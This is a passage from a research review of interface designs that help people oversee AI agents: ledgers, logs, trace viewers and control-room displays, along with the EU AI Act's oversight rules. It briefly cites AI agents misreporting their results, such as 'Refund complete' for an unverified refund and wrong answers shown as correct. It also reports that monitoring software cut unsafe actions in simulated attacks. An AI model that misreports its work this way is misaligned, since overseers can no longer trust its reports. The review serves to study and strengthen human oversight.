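After adjustment for differences between people and tasks, the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points compared with the log. The 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, so the true effect could be a large reduction, no change or a small increase. The evidence that the ledger saved time, by about 5 seconds, is slightly stronger because the interval for that estimate just excludes zero. People's confidence also matched their accuracy slightly better with the ledger than with the log, unlike in the Magentic-UI study.

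The evidence that people need the underlying facts is stronger. Unsafe approvals were 22.5 points lower with the log than with the short description. The researchers give no interval for this difference, but the interval would exclude zero if it were as wide as the one for the difference between the log and the ledger, about 12 points either way.

People with more information also refused more safe requests, which matters when unsafe ones are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are unsafe and people behave as they did in the study. With the short description, they would approve five or six unsafe requests and refuse about 83 safe ones. With the ledger, they would approve two or three unsafe requests, refuse about 140 safe ones, and spend nearly five more hours deciding. The ledger could be worthwhile for payments to strangers but not for $5 store credits. Reviewers who rarely see an unsafe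 request may read less carefully than these volunteers did.

The ledger did not help when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests whether they saw the log or the ledger, perhaps because one sentence is too short to explain the chain.

Participants saw only correct statements, which real software cannot guarantee. In a separate test, the monitoring software flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven, and reported "unknown" for the other six. Nobody has tested whether reviewers would notice a statement that omitted the crucial connection. The same software had a clearer effect when it blocked actions itself. In 120 simulated attacks on one small model, it cut unsafe actions carried out from 52 to 6, while ordinary tasks completed fell from 104 to 100.

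### Looking up facts and recognizing states

In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) tested an interface that shows an agent's reasoning, commands and files in separate views. Eight participants answered questions about agents' work, such as how the agents had spent their time and which files they had produced. With this interface, participants averaged 90 seconds per question and answered 93% correctly, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with an existing dashboard.

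The quiz told participants where to look, and they did not have to find faults in an agent's work or decide whether to approve an action. The online shop's manager might find the refund request faster in such an interface and still believe the customer had received her money.

*The Signal Rail* (Grella, 2026) proposes a one-line display that gives each of 12 agent states its own pattern of movement. When the agent is waiting, the line freezes except for one pulsing marker. When the agent fails, gaps break up the line. The display shows a percentage only if the software reports real progress. Unlike a blank screen, the display could help an overseer tell a waiting agent from a stalled one.

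Grella has not yet tested the display with users. The proposed study would compare it with an ordinary spinner, with and without text labels and with and without color. People may find the movements hard to read. In a study that Grella cites, 1,006 smart-speaker users correctly identified only about 37% of the light patterns tested.

### Overview displays in control rooms

Control-room researchers have compared displays that summarize a whole plant on one screen. In *Evaluating Skill-, Rule-, and Knowledge-based Design*, Vargas (2015) tested three such displays with 48 working operators from a South African energy and chemical company. The operators watched a simulated oil process and clicked a button whenever a gauge changed state, while also running a second, unrelated system.

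The Calm Water display showed readings along a flat line. When something went wrong, the line rose or dipped and the matching button turned bold. The Heat Map was a grid of colored gauges. The Visual Thesaurus drew each type of gauge as a different shape. Each operator used one of the three displays with a conventional diagram of the plant.

| | Calm Water | Heat Map | Visual Thesaurus |
|---|---|---|---|
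| Changes detected in time | 34.9% | 27.9% | 26.8% |
| Average response time | 27 s | 29 s | 38 s |
| Questions about the plant's condition answered correctly | 33% | 40% | 42% |

Calm Water was significantly better than the other two displays for detecting changes, although operators still missed about two-thirds of them. It was not better for understanding the plant. Operators may have watched for bold buttons and ignored everything else. Vargas considers this unlikely because awareness did not differ significantly between the displays. But that is weak evidence with only 16 operators per display, and the average scores suggest that operators did ignore other information. In the first trial, Calm Water users answered only 23% of the questions correctly, though they had caught up by the second.

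No group used the conventional diagram alone, so the study can show that one new display was better than another, but not that any of them improved on the conventional one.

Bowden (2014), in *Influences of Display Design and Task Management Strategy on Situation Awareness*, concluded that how information was presented was largely "inconsequential" to awareness and performance. At a US Air Force research facility, 24 people watched eight simulated processes while doing a reading test. Each person used four displays, which showed numbers or graphics, arranged by type or by position on the equipment. Average awareness scores ranged from 74.8% to 79.7%, and neither these scores nor response times differed significantly between displays.

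That conclusion is too strong for the data. Judging from the reported intervals, the true gap between the best and worst displays could be as large as 12 points. Bowden also analyzed the 96 trials as if each came from a different person, which makes a real difference harder to detect when everyone has used all four displays.

The one exception was that people correctly predicted which process would go wrong next 89% of the time with graphics, compared with 80% with numbers. This was one of eight such comparisons, and eight independent comparisons would produce at least one "significant" result by chance about a third of the time. The advantage is plausible, since a graphic can make an erratic reading easier to see, but it needs another test.

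### Why the results conflict

Adding the user's restriction and the agent's history to a bare prompt had a much larger effect than rearranging the same facts. Bowden's displays all contained the same readings, and the ledger contained the same facts as the log. Both of these comparisons had uncertain results.

The arrangement of information may still matter when the reader would otherwise have to combine facts from different places. Before the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, no single screen showed both how much liquid was flowing into the unit and how much was flowing out, and no display calculated the balance. According to the investigators Bowden quotes, this made it harder for the operator to see that liquid had to be sent to storage.

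Researchers also differ in how many things they change at once. Bowden describes a 2012 experiment by Tharanathan and colleagues in which operators noticed and understood more with a display that grouped moving graphics by function than with one that placed static indicators on a plan of the plant. The improvement may have come from the grouping, the graphics, or both. Bowden separated such features, but doing so may miss benefits that depend on combining several improvements. The pump redesigns that reduced programming errors also combined clearer status with fewer steps.

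The most important difference for AI agents is whether the system has already detected the problem. The software in Vargas's study detected when a gauge had left its normal range and could make a button bold. Magentic-UI had not detected that its answer was wrong, so a display based on its trace could not highlight the error. Better displays can make a detected fault harder to miss, but they help much less with an undetected one, which someone has to think of testing for.

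Small samples could also cause much of the disagreement. In the third Magentic-UI study, people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display, but the true catch rates could still differ by about 28 percentage points in either direction, even if every judgment was independent.

Finally, people use the same display differently. In Bowden's experiment, participants who hurried through the reading test to return to monitoring generally did better than those who avoided it. Participants chose these strategies themselves, so more capable people may have chosen the better one.

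### Which measures have the best support?

Some proposed displays have not been tested for their effect on errors. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, about 15 seconds per answer. They often tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They then designed interfaces on paper. The researchers derived 12 design considerations from these workshops and from research on job design. One is to show overseers where the AI is strong and weak, which could direct their attention to likely errors. Nobody tested whether the interfaces helped people catch more errors.

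The table ranks the measures by strength of evidence, with the best supported first.

| Measure | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| **Shown to reduce errors** | | |
| Show approvers the exact action, the user's restriction and the history | Unsafe approvals fell from 55.0% to 32.5% | Decisions took more than twice as long |
| Simplify the steps and show the device's state, as on the redesigned pumps | Nurses and residents made fewer programming errors | Fewer steps may explain much of the gain |
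| Make detected changes stand out, as Calm Water did | Operators detected 35% of changes, compared with 27% to 28% | No comparison with the old display alone |
| **Shown only to save time** | | |
| Organize the trace for looking up facts, as AgentGUI does | Answers came 55 seconds faster and were more often right | Nobody had to find faulty work |
| State the combined effect of an action, as the ledger does | Decisions were about 5 seconds faster than with a log | The effect on unsafe approvals is uncertain |
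| List requirements and assumptions, as in Magentic-UI | People caught errors about 40 seconds faster | The saving is uncertain, and false confidence rose |
| **Argued but untested** | | |
| Give each agent state its own movement | Grella's design | People may not recognize the movements |
| Follow the 12 considerations from the workshops | Overseers' own accounts of what they need | Overseers may want things that do not help them catch errors |

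The first measure ranks above the pump redesigns only because it concerns AI agents, even though the pump experiments involved working clinicians and the volunteers in the ledger experiment had nothing at stake. The fuller status labels described earlier belong with the untested measures because none of these experiments compared "Refund complete" with "Provider accepted refund, arrival not checked", although the log gave reviewers some of the same information.

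### What Article 14 asks for

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to supply "high-risk" AI systems in a way that enables human overseers to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of automation bias. Overseers must also be able to disregard the output and stop the system. These requirements apply only as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The article does not prescribe a display or set a maximum error rate.

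These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but a regulation that took effect on July 27 postponed them. According to the National Law Review, the new date is December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, credit and critical infrastructure. Leaseurope, a trade association, gives August 2, 2028 for high-risk AI built into products. The news article *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the regulation delayed the human oversight obligations for stand-alone systems without changing them. The shop's returns agent would probably not count as high-risk, but an AI system that grades students' exams probably would.

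Knowing about automation bias is unlikely to be enough alone to prevent misreadings. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* missed most silent defects despite a warning about the tests' limits. Users' approval of a display is also poor evidence that they read it correctly, since participants in the third Magentic-UI study liked the list of requirements that may have made them overconfident.

A provider could test directly how overseers interpret each display by planting known errors and counting how many they catch. This would take more cases than most of the experiments here had. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 54% to 70% in the share of errors caught, a provider would need about 140 independent judgments of planted errors per display, nearly six times as many as in the Magentic-UI study.
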